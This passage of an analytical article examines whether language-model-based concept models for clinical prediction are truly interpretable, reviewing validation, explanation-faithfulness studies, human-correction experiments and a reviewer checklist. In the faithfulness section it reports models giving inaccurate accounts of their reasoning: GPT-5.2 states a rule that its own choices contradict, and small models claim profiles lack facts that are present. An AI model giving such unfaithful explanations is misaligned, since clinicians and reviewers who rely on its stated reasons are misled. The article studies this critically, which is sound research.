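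Such trust applies only to what the laboratory tested, so tests on blood don't show that an analyser works on urine. Similarly, good answers about alcohol at one hospital don't show that a language model will answer well at another, or that it can judge whether a patient has family support. If two hospitals used the same questions and weights but only one had checked the answers on its own notes, only that hospital could fairly call its model interpretable.

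The comparison is imperfect because engineers know how an analyser detects potassium and can predict what will disturb its readings. Nobody can do the same for a language model, whose answers may change when somebody rewords the question. A validation study therefore gives good evidence about texts like the ones it tested and much weaker evidence about unusual ones.

### A fact, a judgement and a restated label

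The disagreement nearly disappears for a concrete question such as "Does the note mention alcohol use?" A reader who doubts a "yes" can look for the sentence without knowing how the language model found it. A "no" takes longer to check because the reader has to read the whole note. Even this question needs a rule for phrases like "denies alcohol", which mentions alcohol but not its use. With that rule and a measured error rate, the feature is about as understandable as one a clerk filled in.

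The answer to "Is the condition life-threatening?", which McInerney and colleagues also used, is harder to check. No sentence in the note settles it, so a doctor who disagrees with the language model is giving a second opinion, which doesn't prove the model wrong. An analyst can still ask several doctors and see whether the model agrees with them as well as they agree with each other. If the doctors often disagree, the weight describes whatever the model counts as "life-threatening", and nobody can state that criterion.

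Vague questions also make almost any weight look reasonable. In the readmission model, this question ranked last, which the team found intuitive. Perhaps such patients die or enter hospice instead of returning. But a high weight would have seemed just as reasonable, because very sick patients who go home are often readmitted.

The worst case is a question that nearly repeats the outcome, such as "Is the patient at risk of death?" in a model that predicts death. McInerney and colleagues point out that this only moves the problem, since someone now has to explain what in the record led to the answer. Short paths and short questions don't make such a model interpretable. A tree with the single question "Will this patient die?" would do better on both measures than any tree that listed symptoms. Validating the answers doesn't help either, because even answers that matched the deaths perfectly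 wouldn't tell the reader why these patients were in danger.

An analyst can measure how far a suspicious question replaces the others by fitting the final model three times. If the AUROC is 0.80 with all ten questions, 0.79 with the suspicious question alone and 0.70 without it, the other nine add almost nothing to the prediction, and the list of ten gives a false impression of how the model works. If the AUROC without the suspicious question were 0.79 instead, the analyst could delete that question with little loss in performance.

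### Does the language model's own reason help?

An analyst can also ask the answering model to explain each answer. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, but a faithful explanation should help people predict the model's answers in similar cases.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models made two-way decisions about short profiles, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Another language model, the predictor, saw a model's decision about one patient and guessed its decision about a second patient, who differed in at most two features. The predictor guessed once without the first model's stated reason and once with it. The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the reason removes:

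gain = (accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is 10/30, or 33%. Averaged over five predictors, the gain was between 11% and 37%, depending on the model that gave the reasons. So the reasons contain information about the model's behaviour, but most of the predictors' errors remain.

Some reasons misled the predictors. In about 5% to 15% of cases, all five guessed wrongly after reading the reason. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it contradicted this explanation by swerving and killing the men.

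Mayne and colleagues also replaced each reason with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was smaller for the other four families. They emphasise this drop because it suggests that a model's own reasons contain information about it that another model's reasons lack. But about nine tenths of the gain remained, so a nurse who reads a stated reason learns mainly what any sensible reader of the note might have said, and only a little about the model. The commercial models showed no clear improvement with size, so newer ones may not have solved the problem.

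More careful prompting can make a model's explanations more convincing without making them more faithful. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten open models classify film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each model then made the smallest edit it expected to change its answer, and classified the edited text again. Larger models changed their answers more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. When a model first had to name the key evidence, its edits were smaller and fell more often on words that people had marked as important, but they changed its answer less often.

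Reasons for a "no" need extra care because they are often claims that something is missing from the text. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, prompted small open models to choose between short profiles and name what the rejected one lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. In one experiment, adding a fact that really was missing changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence, but this result did not clearly recur with other models.

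For feature questions, it is more useful to ask the language model for the sentence that supports a "yes". A program can confirm that the sentence is in the note, and a nurse can judge whether it justifies the answer. The analyst can then delete the sentence and ask the question again. If the answer is still "yes", either another passage supports it or the model was relying on something else. This test examines the model's behaviour rather than its explanation of that behaviour, though it doesn't reveal the computation.

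### What happens when people correct the concepts

The case for contestable models assumes that people will notice wrong answers and correct them. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 people in two experiments. In one, people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, they sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each person judged ten items, with one of four levels of help from a concept bottleneck model. The model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds, and was right about eight of the ten items. Nobody learned during the experiment whether their choices were correct.

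| Help from the model | Emails, correct | Sparrows, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

People who saw the concepts did clearly better than people with no support, but the overall differences between the last three rows are not statistically significant. The model alone would have scored 80%, only about three points below people who saw the concepts. The concepts did help people avoid some of the model's mistakes. When the model misjudged an email, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

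About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Without them, the last score for sparrows rises to 86%, which is only just significantly better than the label alone. But people who chose to make changes may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that this can't be the whole explanation, because leaving out the same kind of people made no difference for emails. That is reasonable, though care may matter more when the evidence is visible in a photograph.

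The correction rates are less encouraging. People changed only 22% of the wrong concept values for emails and 33% for sparrows. If the third of people who made no changes saw about as many errors as everyone else, the rest still fixed only about a third of the errors in emails and half of those in sparrows. People overall also changed 9% of the right values for emails and 5% for sparrows. The email concepts were partly a matter of opinion. Two of the authors labelled them independently and agreed on 74% of the values, compared with 90% for the birds. This fits the difference between asking about alcohol and asking whether a condition is life-threatening.

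*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller study with 12 dermatology clinicians and 104 other people, mostly university staff and students. Each clinician diagnosed ten photographs of skin conditions. Those who changed concept values were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. Only 14 of their 93 changes altered the model's prediction.

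The other participants played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. They agreed with the model in 87% of the games where they changed a concept and 77% of the rest, but changing concepts did not make them significantly more accurate. Part of the extra agreement comes from the scoring, because Furby and colleagues counted a match with any suggestion the model made before or after the change. In both tasks, people's changes often made the concept values more accurate without improving the model's predictions. Furby and colleagues conclude that people and the model weighted the concepts differently.

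Corrections may work even less well in a typical question-based model. Bogani and colleagues fitted their final model to correct concept labels, so a corrected value matched the data used to learn the weights. A question-based model usually learns its weights from the language model's answers, so its prediction can stay wrong even after a nurse has checked an answer, as in the earlier example of patients who live alone.

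### What user studies rarely test

Bogani and colleagues note that most user studies of concept-based explanations measure whether people find them clear or informative, and seldom whether people make better decisions. Neither their own experiments nor those of Furby and colleagues used a language model that answers questions about long professional documents. A busy doctor reading a 20-page record may check far fewer answers than a paid volunteer looking at one photograph.

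It is also uncertain whether readers can predict the model's answers, because Mayne and colleagues tested language models as predictors, not people. A hospital could test its own staff by giving nurses 50 notes and asking them to write down, for each question, the right answer and the answer they expect from the model. If the nurses know the right answers but can't predict the model's mistakes, they understand the question better than they understand the feature.

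A separate test should measure whether staff notice wrong answers. An analyst could reverse 20 of 200 correct answers in a trial that doesn't affect patients, and count how many the staff report. Some of the reversed answers should come from cases the model still predicts correctly, because people have little reason to check those. McInerney and colleagues show a case in which the prediction was right although a feature had the wrong influence. They also warn that clinicians may not check even the answers that are easy to verify, and that an explanation can make clinical sense while the facts behind it are false.

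### What a reviewer should ask to see

Before accepting the word "interpretable", a reviewer should ask the developers for the following:

1. The exact wording of every question, with its definitions, its rule for missing information and the share of texts with a "yes". If a question comes close to restating the outcome, the developers should report the model's accuracy with that question alone and without it.
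2. All the weights, or the whole tree, and a few real cases that the reviewer can calculate by hand. The reviewer should also see whether the weights keep their signs when the developers reword the questions or use another language model.
3. The sensitivity and specificity of each question on texts from the place where people will use the model, and how often human readers agreed with each other.
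4. The effect of corrections. The developers should replace the machine answers with reference answers and report whether the predictions improve. They should then let staff make corrections without seeing the reference answers, and count the errors that staff fix and the right answers that they spoil.
5. The accuracy gained or lost against an opaque model trained on the same texts and outcomes, with an interval for the difference. The result can differ by task: Grari and colleagues' best question tree beat BERT on film reviews but lost to it on tuberculosis, where accuracy matters much more.
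6. The accuracy after replacing the questions with irrelevant ones, a comparison that Tapli and colleagues want to make standard for concept models. If accuracy hardly falls, the wording of the original questions doesn't explain the predictions.

Developers who can supply only the questions and weights have shown that the final model is readable. To call the whole model interpretable, they also need evidence that the language model answers each question as written and that people can find and correct wrong answers.
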